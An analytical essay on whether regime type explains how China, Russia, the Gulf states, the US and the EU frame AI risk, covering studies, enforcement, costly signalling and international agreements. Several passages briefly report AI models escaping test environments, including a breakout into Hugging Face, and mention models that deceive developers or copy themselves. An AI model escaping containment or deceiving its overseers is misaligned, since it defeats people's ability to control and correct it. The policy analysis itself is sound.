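Autocrats may see AI mainly as a danger to their own rule. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) describes two problems that every dictator faces: controlling the population, and sharing power with allies who could turn on the ruler. A tool that writes persuasive text for almost nothing makes the population harder to control. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism online but deleted posts that might bring people together in protest. If so, the AI policies of autocracies should mention a danger to the ruling party, family or president, and those of democracies should not mention a comparable danger. This regime-danger hypothesis fails if the policies of most autocracies don't mention one.

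Democracies may speak more of catastrophe because voters and researchers can press them to. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) argues that leaders who need broad support must provide public goods, whereas leaders who depend on a small circle can reward its members instead. Protection from a catastrophe is a public good, since a government can hardly provide it to some citizens and deny it to others. Amartya Sen similarly argued that famines do not occur in working democracies because the press reports hunger early and governments that ignore it lose elections. The public-pressure hypothesis fails if an autocracy writes just as openly about mass death or human survival, or if a democracy stops discussing them while its voters are still worried.

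Autocracies may also fear losing control of AI more than democracies do, because their rulers value control. Ronald Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) describes rulers who cannot tell which subordinates are loyal, since frightened subordinates always claim to be. An AI system that behaves well only while its developers are testing it would pose the same problem. This control hypothesis fails if autocracies differ from each other as much as they differ from democracies, or if democracies write about the danger in more detail.

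None of these scholars was writing about how governments describe AI, so each hypothesis extends a theory beyond its original subject. The public-pressure and control hypotheses also make opposite predictions, because losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe. Someone who held both could treat any result as support. Testing them separately requires judging the public-pressure hypothesis only by references to mass death, societal collapse or extinction, and the control hypothesis only by references to systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

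### What the larger comparisons measured

Researchers have compared hundreds of AI policies, but few have sorted the governments by regime, and hardly any have looked for catastrophe.

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers read eight government policies line by line: five from China, two from the EU, and Biden's 2023 order. They added 16 policies from nine AI companies and identified 314 risks in total, grouped into 45 broader categories. The EU and China each covered 23 of these categories. The category "Disrupting Social Order", which includes subverting state authority, appeared only in Chinese rules and the policies of two Chinese companies.

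That result fits the regime-danger hypothesis, but the sample included only one autocracy, so the difference could be due to anything else particular to China. The American order also had its own category, harm to workers. The counts are rough too. The paper gives the American total as 20 in one place and 16 in another, and it says seven risks are common to all three governments but lists ten. The closest of these to loss of control is "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems". The paper deliberately leaves out company policies that set limits on dangerous capabilities, where catastrophic risks are most likely to appear. The comparison is also out of date, since Trump has revoked the American order and China has published two safety frameworks.

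When the researchers included the EU's recitals, they found 23 categories of risk, but only seven came with mandatory requirements. A later count that ignores whether a sentence is legally binding could therefore make the EU look worried about roughly three times as many kinds of risk as its binding rules cover.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) lists 20 national strategies, all from 2017 to 2021, and scores how well each government's goals match its forecasting methods and policy tools. Two coders worked independently and agreed fairly well (0.78 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the paper groups countries by style of governance rather than regime type, and its "state-directed" group puts France with China, Singapore and the UAE. None of its 12 categories of goals concerns catastrophic risk, so the study cannot test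 any of the three hypotheses.

Some evidence suggests that a government's style of governance is a poor guide to how it frames AI risk. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, coded 1,829 policy measures from 22 countries and the EU. They found no consistent link between how heavily a government planned to intervene and how inclined it was to take responsibility for AI's effects on society.

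In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) evaluate China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as a comparator. They score each government's laws, guidance and institutions as a whole, as of 15 August 2026, and record legal force separately, which avoids the problem with recitals. However, they do not set out to test regime type, and they warn that the countries, which they chose for contrast, do not represent governments in general.

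#### A rough check on African strategies

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) did not test regime type either in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, but their ratings allow a rough check. They read 35 speeches and other statements from ten African states and the African Union, and the strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy, while the emphasis on safety varied from low to high. The table sorts the safety ratings by each country's status in Freedom House's 2025 report.

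| Freedom House status | Emphasis on safety in the national strategy |
|---|---|
| Free | Ghana medium-high, South Africa medium, Senegal low |
| Partly Free | Morocco and Nigeria high, Kenya medium-high; Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Zambia low |
| Not Free | Ethiopia and Rwanda medium-high, Egypt low |

There is no sign of a regime effect. The three Not Free countries rate slightly higher than the three Free ones, and the two highest ratings are in the middle group. With only thirteen countries, a modest effect could easily go undetected. "Safety" here also mostly means disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to highly capable AI systems or to the concentration of power in any of the countries.

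The choice of document mattered at least as much. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-high rating for safety, but its leaders' speeches received a low one.

#### The studies that do sort by regime

Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compared early national plans, including India's and France's from 2018, by type of government. Democracies addressed ethics and governance more than autocracies did. Among the democracies, those with less mature technology were more likely to address these subjects. This is the best evidence that regime type predicts something about official AI texts, but it concerns ethics in general and predates the debate over advanced models, and Brookings published no figures for the size of the gap.

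A master's thesis by Söderwall and Telešova (2025), *A Comparative Study with LDA and BERTopic*, has a much larger sample but a serious flaw. It covers AI policies from 70 countries, collected through 761 working links and sorted into the four regime classes of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU). It then applies topic models, which are programs that group related words or passages. The texts emphasised rules for existing technology in full democracies, military development in flawed democracies, putting AI into practice in hybrid regimes, and research and state control in authoritarian regimes.

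Only about 6% of the text came from the hybrid and authoritarian countries, about 185,000 of 3.1 million words and word-like units. Söderwall and Telešova also fitted a separate model to each class, so the results have no common scale, and a theme can stand out in one class without taking up more space there than elsewhere. The EIU counts the United States as a flawed democracy, so the military theme may partly reflect that one country. Söderwall and Telešova translated foreign texts with Google's software, which has to render a word like *anquan* as either "safety" or "security".

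The closest thing to a proper test, Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, is unfinished. It uses language models and human checks to measure Entman's four elements of a frame in the national AI strategies of 86 countries from 2017 to 2026, then relates the results to income, region, regime type and AI capacity. The preliminary findings are that most strategies combine several frames, that building national capacity is the most common emphasis, and that worries about sovereignty and foreign dependence are concentrated in lower-income and middle-power states. Zhumadilov has not yet reported a result for regime type.

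### How the hypotheses fare on the five cases

The table summarises what the main texts of the five governments contain. It treats the Gulf states as one case.

| | Danger to those in power | Mass death, collapse or extinction | AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Clear, from the state security minister | Clear, in Framework 2.0 and *Qiushi* | Clear, in both frameworks and Xi's speech |
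| Russia | Partial: foreign values and shutdown from abroad | Rare: Putin's 2024 interview | Rare: one clause in a voluntary code |
| Gulf states | Hardly any | Rare: two of three endorsed Bletchley | Hardly any |
| United States | None | AI-made weapons in most texts | Present in 2023, absent in 2025, back in 2026 |
| EU | None, though it protects democratic processes | City-wide harm in a recital | Clear, in the Code of Practice |

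The regime-danger hypothesis fits the evidence best. Chen Yixin states it almost outright, and Putin's fear of foreign values is a milder form of the same concern. But the Gulf monarchies are as autocratic as Russia, and their AI policies hardly mention this concern. Their rulers may leave it out because they deal with dissent through other laws, such as the Emirati law on rumours and cybercrime, and do not want to alarm investors. However, if silence counts as evidence of fear, no document could contradict the hypothesis.

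The result also depends on how a researcher classifies the EU. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists harm to democratic processes as a risk, and because those processes are the EU's own political system, a researcher could count this as concern for the regime too. But unlike Chen, who wants to keep leaders in power, European lawmakers want to protect voters' ability to replace them.

The public-pressure hypothesis fails as stated above. Framework 2.0 and *Qiushi* discuss human survival, but the AI Act does not. Democracies have also changed their language a great deal while remaining democracies. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that many American policymakers acknowledged extreme risks from both misuse and loss of control. In 2023, the G7 democracies published a code of conduct that covered models able to copy themselves. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating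 From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity never uses the word "safety".

Democracy may predict how widely officials disagree in public better than it predicts what the government's main documents contain. Members of Congress and their advisers have made proposals as far apart as racing to build general AI and banning superintelligence, and some members argue with the president in public. In China, a scientist may use the party's newspaper to call for an AI slowdown, but no senior official has backed such a call.

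The control hypothesis, that autocrats naturally fear machines they cannot command, has the weakest support. If it were right, Russian and Gulf officials should share China's concern about loss of control, but they do not. The five autocracies' V-Dem scores are too similar to explain why their texts differ so much. The most detailed official rules on loss of control come from a democratic bloc, in the EU's Code of Practice.

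#### Changes within one country

Comparing a country with itself over time removes many other differences, such as culture and size. China has remained a closed autocracy with a score near zero since 2023, but its texts have gone from a single sentence on human control to a warning about human survival. Something other than regime type must have caused that change.

In the United States, Trump dropped loss of control from the government's framing of AI risk in 2025, the year V-Dem lowered the country's regime class. He partly returned to it in the September 2026 accord, after a series of incidents at American AI companies. Democracy had not recovered and Trump was still president, so neither a change in regime class nor a change of president explains the return.

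Elections help explain the first change, because they let a new president cancel a predecessor's order within hours. In this way, democracy affects how stable the framing is, but not which danger officials choose. The effect also depends on the type of document, since the EU's rules are part of a statute and a new Commission could not remove them in its first week.

#### Different kinds of autocracy

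Perhaps the label "autocracy" is too broad. Barbara Geddes and other political scientists distinguish party, military and personal dictatorships from monarchies, and China, Russia and the Gulf states fall into different categories. A ruling party with its own theory journals and technical committees may simply produce more texts about distant dangers than a royal court does.

But the sample has only one party state, China, and one personal regime, Russia, so comparing these two regime types is little more than comparing two countries. The monarchies offer a slightly better check. Iluobe and Selvan found that Morocco, whose king holds extensive power, had emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country they studied. Morocco is freer than the Gulf monarchies, but it shows that a country with a powerful king can still emphasise these risks.

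### The rival explanations

#### Leading developers at home

A government may worry about losing control of AI only when its own companies build the most capable systems. This hypothesis fits the contrast between China and the other autocracies well. Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments in mid-2026 placed China's best models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Russia and the Gulf states are much further behind. The hypothesis also fits the African strategies, which come from countries that mostly use models made elsewhere.

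The presence of leading developers does not easily explain the EU's position, because the EU has few of them and the most detailed rules. One answer is that European regulators supervise the models sold in their market, wherever the developers are based, so they are also responsible for those models. That is reasonable, but it changes the explanation to fit the result. The American texts of 2025 are harder to explain, since the country led the world in AI and its president's main plan did not mention loss of control. Having a leading developer seems to give officials a reason to discuss the danger, but it does not ensure that they do.

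#### Dependence on foreign chips

Governments that rely on foreign hardware have reason to see AI as a question of sovereignty. China and Russia complain about export restrictions, and von der Leyen talks about independence. Zhumadilov's preliminary results are consistent with this. But the Gulf states depend on American chips as much as anyone and complain far less, presumably because the United States lets them buy the chips. So the framing may depend more on whether the supplier is hostile than on whether it is foreign.

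Dependence on foreign suppliers explains little about how a government frames catastrophic AI risk. China, the EU and Russia all worry about foreign suppliers, but China and the EU also worry about losing control of AI, while Russia's concern is almost entirely about suppliers.

#### Expert networks

An "epistemic community", a term the political scientist Peter Haas made popular in 1992, is a group of experts in several countries who share an understanding of a problem and advise their governments on it. Yoshua Bengio worked with both Chinese scientists and the drafters of the EU's Code, which may help explain why the Chinese and European lists of dangerous behaviour are so similar. Russian officials had little contact with this group, and the best-known Russian scholar of extinction risk had no visible effect on the strategy.

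Such experts can still reach the leadership in an autocracy. Matthew Evangelista argued in 1995 that Soviet scientists with foreign contacts struggled to do so, but that a centralised state could adopt their ideas quickly once they succeeded. One weakness of this explanation is that experts can have access to a government without influencing it. Saudi officials helped to prepare the *International AI Safety Report*, yet their own risk framework barely mentions the danger. American experts kept warning the White House throughout 2025, but Trump stopped listening.

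#### Public opinion

Voters in democracies seem warier of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the EIU's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. For each extra point of democracy, acceptance of AI was 0.13 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.05 points with controls for age, education, income and knowledge of AI, but remained statistically significant. It also persisted when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. The corresponding gap in trust in AI was no longer significant with all the controls.

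This supports the first half of the public-pressure hypothesis, but the study compares countries at one moment, so it cannot show that democracy causes the wariness. People in autocracies may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Region may matter as well. Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most Latin American countries are democracies, so regime type alone would not predict this pattern.

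Worry also affects which rules people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety over innovation more strongly than the rest.

There is little evidence in Washington for the second half of the hypothesis, that governments follow these worries. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That same month, Trump promised the UN that he would encourage the technology. Congress has been more responsive, and pressure from voters may take an election or two to influence the president.

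Journalists and voters do not all press governments toward the same framing, either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that newspapers in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa covered different risks, as did American outlets with different political leanings. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China and found that both groups trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. Leaders in either country can therefore blame the other without losing much public support.

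#### Who wrote the text

In AI policy, similar offices in different regimes often write similar things, which fits quite well with the American official Rufus Miles's rule that "where you stand depends on where you sit".

| Type of author | In autocracies | In democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | China's Ministry of State Security: subversion, espionage, cyberattacks | US intelligence agencies: theft of models, cyberattacks |
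| Technical bodies | China's cybersecurity standards committee: loss of control among many risks | Drafters of the EU Code: loss of control among four risks |
| Officials who promote AI | The UAE's AI minister: people exaggerate the danger | Trump's adviser David Sacks: the "doomer" story was wrong |

An official's job tends to affect what they emphasise about AI, such as enemies for an intelligence chief or potential customers for a minister trying to attract data centres. Part of the apparent difference between China and the UAE may therefore come from comparing a Chinese technical committee with an Emirati minister seeking investment.

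This explanation has limits too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American centre, CAISI, concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. These are similar bodies in two democracies, and they probably differ because the White House told CAISI what to study. Which office writes a document matters most when political leaders have not already decided what it should say.

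### Why five governments cannot settle it

If exactly two of the five governments warned clearly about loss of control and chance decided which two, each of the ten possible pairs would be equally likely. Only one pair consists of the United States and the EU, so even a perfect split between the two democracies and the three autocracies would arise by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want odds below one in twenty before they take a result seriously.

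A perfect fit by luck becomes more likely when someone looks for several patterns. If three independent hypotheses each have a one in ten chance of fitting perfectly by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Counting the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar separately would not add three independent pieces of evidence, because they are neighbours that buy chips from the same supplier and watch one another's policies closely. With seven governments there are 21 possible pairs, so the chance of a perfect split would fall to 4.8%, just under the usual 5% limit, but that calculation treats the three states as independent.

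China discusses loss of control, as the EU does, while Russia is silent on it, so autocracies do not all treat the subject the same way. They could still differ mildly from democracies on average, but the difference might be visible only across a hundred countries. These cases also cannot separate the possible explanations. Russia, for example, is autocratic, behind in AI, cut off from foreign chips and isolated from the expert networks, and any of these could explain its silence.

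### A study that could settle more of it

A better study would begin with texts that every government writes for the same audience. Leaders and ministers speak at the UN General Assembly each September, and their speeches are easier to compare than a Saudi scoring manual and a Russian decree. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 39 speeches mentioned AI in 2023, up from two in 2017. That is a small sample, so the study would need to add later years. It should also include one domestic strategy and one security agency text from each country, because governments may tell foreigners something different from what they tell their own officials.

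Human coders who read the original languages would then record whether each text names a danger to the rulers, a catastrophe or a loss of control. The researchers should hide country names where possible. Language models could speed up the coding, but Carvão, Adler and colleagues warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that the results vary with the model and the wording of the request, so two people should check a large sample by hand. The researchers would have to publish their hypotheses and coding rules before starting.

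The sample has to be large. If 40% of democracies and 20% of autocracies mentioned loss of control, a study would need about 82 countries of each type, or 164 of the 179 countries V-Dem rates, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual threshold. With Zhumadilov's 86 countries, evenly divided, the gap would have to be roughly 20% versus 50% to have the same chance of being detected, though he gains some precision by measuring how much a text emphasizes a frame, not just whether the frame appears.

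The statistical model would compare texts by the same type of author and include measures of each rival explanation. Regime type may affect framing through expert networks and public opinion. For instance, democracies may let experts speak freely, and those experts may then persuade officials. Controlling for the experts' influence would hide part of democracy's effect, so the researchers should report results with and without that control. They should also follow countries whose regime type changes and check whether the framing changes afterwards. If the framing changes only when a new leader takes office or a local AI company has an accident, regime type is probably not the cause.

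Even this study would leave one gap, because China is the only autocracy close to the frontier of AI. Adding more countries would not show whether Chinese officials write about loss of control because the country's companies are so advanced or for some other reason specific to China. A second autocracy with a leading developer would provide a test. The UAE has the money and data centres to produce one, and its AI minister has already said publicly that he thinks the danger is exaggerated.

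## Do governments act on what their documents say?

Of the five governments, only the EU can fine a company for neglecting the risk that people lose control of its AI model. By early December 2026, it had not opened a formal case. China makes companies test models before release, mainly for forbidden political content. The US government tests the most advanced models if their developers agree. The main documents from Russia and the Gulf states contain little about loss of control and set up no tests for it.

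### Why official words are weak evidence

A president can warn of an AI catastrophe and approve a new data centre on the same day with almost no political damage. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. An insincere government can make them as easily as a sincere one, so they are weak evidence of sincerity.

Officials also write for different readers, and a text meant for foreigners may differ from one that ministries have to carry out. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that China's Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, although its drafters published an English translation with it. The drafters released it at a domestic cybersecurity event. At the UN the following week, Chinese officials instead presented a vague plan for spreading AI through the world's economies. A text for domestic use is better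 evidence of what officials think, since they expect somebody to act on it.

A costly signal is an act that a government would avoid if it did not mean what it said. Suppose any government gains 10 points if it is believed. It loses 1 point by giving a speech, so every government gives one. A sincere government that lets foreign inspectors into the country's best laboratory loses 6 points through disruption and leaked secrets. An insincere government loses 15, because the inspectors would also find what it had promised to stop, so only the sincere government gains by letting them in.

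*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* credits the political scientist James Fearon with the two best-known kinds of signal, tying hands and sinking costs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applies these and two others to AI in a brief that CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* condenses:

- A government ties its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test AI models.
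- It sinks costs by paying at the start, for example by setting up a licensing system for algorithms.
- It pays in instalments if the promise needs continuing work, such as accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- It can also pay early and recover some of the cost later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Tying hands can work in democracies because voters can punish a leader who backs down. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008, from evidence on military disputes, that party elites can do the same in some autocracies. By her argument, a promise from Xi would be more credible than one from a monarch whose courtiers cannot remove him.

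Even a costly signal can fail to persuade. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) found in three experiments that people with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not give way as the senders expected. Beijing could therefore send a costly signal that it takes AI safety seriously and still not convince Washington.

### China tests what a model will say

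China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Companies must also file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. A technical document from 2024, which became a national standard the next year, explains how to test a model. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate sample of questions that the model should not answer, it must refuse at least 95%.

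The 31 risks do not include loss of control. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could run a dangerous system internally without an assessment.

Sheehan and Singer say the core driver of China's binding AI rules up to October 2025 was control over politically sensitive content. No Chinese national rule in force at the end of 2025 required a test for loss of control. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but leaves the details to later rules. Writers in the party press were still proposing red lines and compulsory human fallbacks in late 2026, which suggests that companies were not yet required to have them.

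### The EU has begun to ask questions

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. Officials can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose the Act's fines. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

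The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss incidents of lost control and recursive self-improvement.

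OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. By December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

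The cases may fail because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 helps the Commission because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. If the exemption does, the EU's duty on loss of control will not cover the stage at which the best-known escapes have happened.

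The AI Office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai.

#### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

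The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before enforcement began, and delayed a much larger part of the same law. It moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

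The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Lawmakers may have delayed the high-risk rules because they now care more about runaway models than about unfair hiring software, but it is at least as likely that they did so because the technical standards companies need to follow those rules were late. The delay also has some bearing on catastrophic risk, since one of the postponed categories is AI that helps run power and water systems.

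### The United States tests by agreement

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute in August 2026, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and Congress has not passed one since. Federal testing therefore depends mostly on developers' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Government staff can examine a model before its release, and developers may supply a version with weaker safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Reducing safeguards makes the tests more informative, because a model that refuses to design a pathogen may still be able to do it.

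On 3 August the White House completed the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order had called for. It covers AI models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the text or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Hacking ability is relevant to loss of control because a model needs it to escape from a secure test. But the July incident was alarming because nobody had ordered the breakout, and a test of skill cannot show whether a model would break out without being told to.

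The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators who answer to the White House may find it hard to publish results that embarrass it.

The September accord now has some deadlines. Its signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to adopt control standards and board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

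California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks. The federal government had no comparable rule when Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

#### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest case of the administration making a sacrifice for its position. The Pentagon was willing to give up one of the best models available to keep a supplier from setting conditions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence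 work.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

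This conduct matches what the White House says about suppliers, but it is harder to reconcile with the accord that Trump and Anthropic signed four days after the ruling. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models and keep them in check, which requires some continuing influence over those models. The Pentagon had just persuaded a court that such influence was dangerous.

### Russia and the Gulf states

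Russia's amended strategy does not create a body to test models for loss of control, and the mandate of Putin's AI commission refers only to "key risks and threats". The binding rules deal with smaller accidents, such as a driverless lorry hitting a car. Since a 2024 amendment, companies that try out AI under Russia's special experimental regimes have had to insure themselves against harm to others, but no insurer could cover the collapse of a society. The security services could be testing models in secret, so a lack of public evidence is a weaker sign of inaction in Russia than it would be in the EU.

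The Emirati firm G42 published a safety framework in 2025 that sets thresholds for dangerous biological and cyber abilities in AI. The UAE's own policies have no such thresholds, and no Emirati regulator enforces G42's, which the company wrote for itself. Saudi Arabia's voluntary risk framework and Qatar's banking rules do not set enforceable thresholds of this kind either.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have accepted one real burden, the American security and reporting conditions on advanced chips. Accepting these conditions is meant to reassure Washington that the chips are safe from theft and diversion. It doesn't show whether either government fears what people might build with them.

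### Insincerity or delay?

Governments may warn about loss of control because it sounds responsible, while regulating what they really care about. China offers the best evidence for this. Its regulators feared what chatbots might say, and they had binding rules on generative AI in force less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. In September 2024, Framework 1.0 described AI seeking power, but more than a year later developers still faced no compulsory test for it. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

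On a more charitable reading, nobody yet knows how to write a good rule. Counting how often a chatbot repeats a banned slogan is much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its developers once it detected that they were no longer watching. Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere, and that China's tests for frontier dangers lag behind American ones. They also show Chinese officials turning guidance into standards quickly. The standards committee drafted a list of standards four months after Framework 1.0 and began recruiting drafters for a formal risk-grading standard ten days after Framework 2.0.

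The charitable reading fits the EU well, since lawmakers gave the Commission powers before anyone had seen a model escape, and officials used them within weeks of receiving them. It fits China only partly, because ignorance can excuse the lack of a precise test, but Beijing could already require companies to report escapes or keep a working off switch without any new science. "Low priority" is probably a fairer description of China's position than "insincere". The gap between words and actions is smaller for the White House because it has promised so little. In Russia and the Gulf, official documents barely mention the subject and governments have done almost nothing about it.

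### What to look for in a new statement

The following questions can help an analyst decide how seriously to take a government's announcement that it will keep AI under human control.

1. Does the text name a test that a model must pass, or an ability that no model may have?
2. Who can punish a company that ignores it, and from what date? The American deadline for hiring auditors is easy to check, but the accord has no penalty for missing it.
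3. Do officials repeat the words to the people who must carry them out? In China, the number of a standard is a useful clue, because compulsory national standards begin with "GB" and recommended ones with "GB/T".
4. Has the government hired evaluators, and can they publish bad news? An AI Office with 200 model testers would be better evidence than another speech by von der Leyen.
5. Does the rule cover models that a company uses only internally, and those that the armed forces use?
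6. Would the government have done the same thing for another reason? Russian demands for home-grown models also serve Russian industry, so they prove little about safety. It would be much more convincing if Beijing held back a leading Chinese model, or Washington an American one, because it had failed a test for loss of control.

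## What have these governments agreed on so far?

The United States and China have endorsed several short political statements and promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they added a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have no agreement that limits the AI models either country may build or lets one inspect the other's laboratories. The table lists the main agreements in order.

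| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | Danger named | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Russia, Qatar | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or not | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | China, Russia | Weapons; AI that evades oversight or copies itself | None |
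| Two UN resolutions (March and July 2024) | Adopted without a vote | Nobody | Unsafe design; unequal access | Recommendations |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | US, China | Russia | A machine deciding on nuclear use | None |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries and the EU, including China | US, Britain | Unequal access, lost jobs, concentrated markets | None |
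| UN panel and dialogue (August 2025) | Adopted without a vote | The US later opposed the panel | None in particular | Creates two bodies without powers |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Some UN members | Little beyond untrustworthy AI | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | US, China | Open only to these two | "Risks" and "incidents", undefined | None |
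| Talks on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Members of a UN weapons convention, including the US, China and Russia | Nobody blocked it | Weapons that select and attack targets themselves | Undecided |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from some of its own politicians, but did not invite Russia. The countries that signed the summit's declaration promised little more than to identify shared risks and support an international network of researchers.

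Ministers went further in Seoul six months later. They described AI that deceives people, evades oversight or copies itself without permission as a possible severe risk, and agreed to work out thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China attended but did not sign, and gave no detailed public reason. It may have been wary of the other countries involved, since the summit also launched a plan for national AI safety institutes to work together, and only the United States and its partners belonged to it. China probably did not object to the description of the danger, because its own Framework 1.0 listed similar behaviour four months later.

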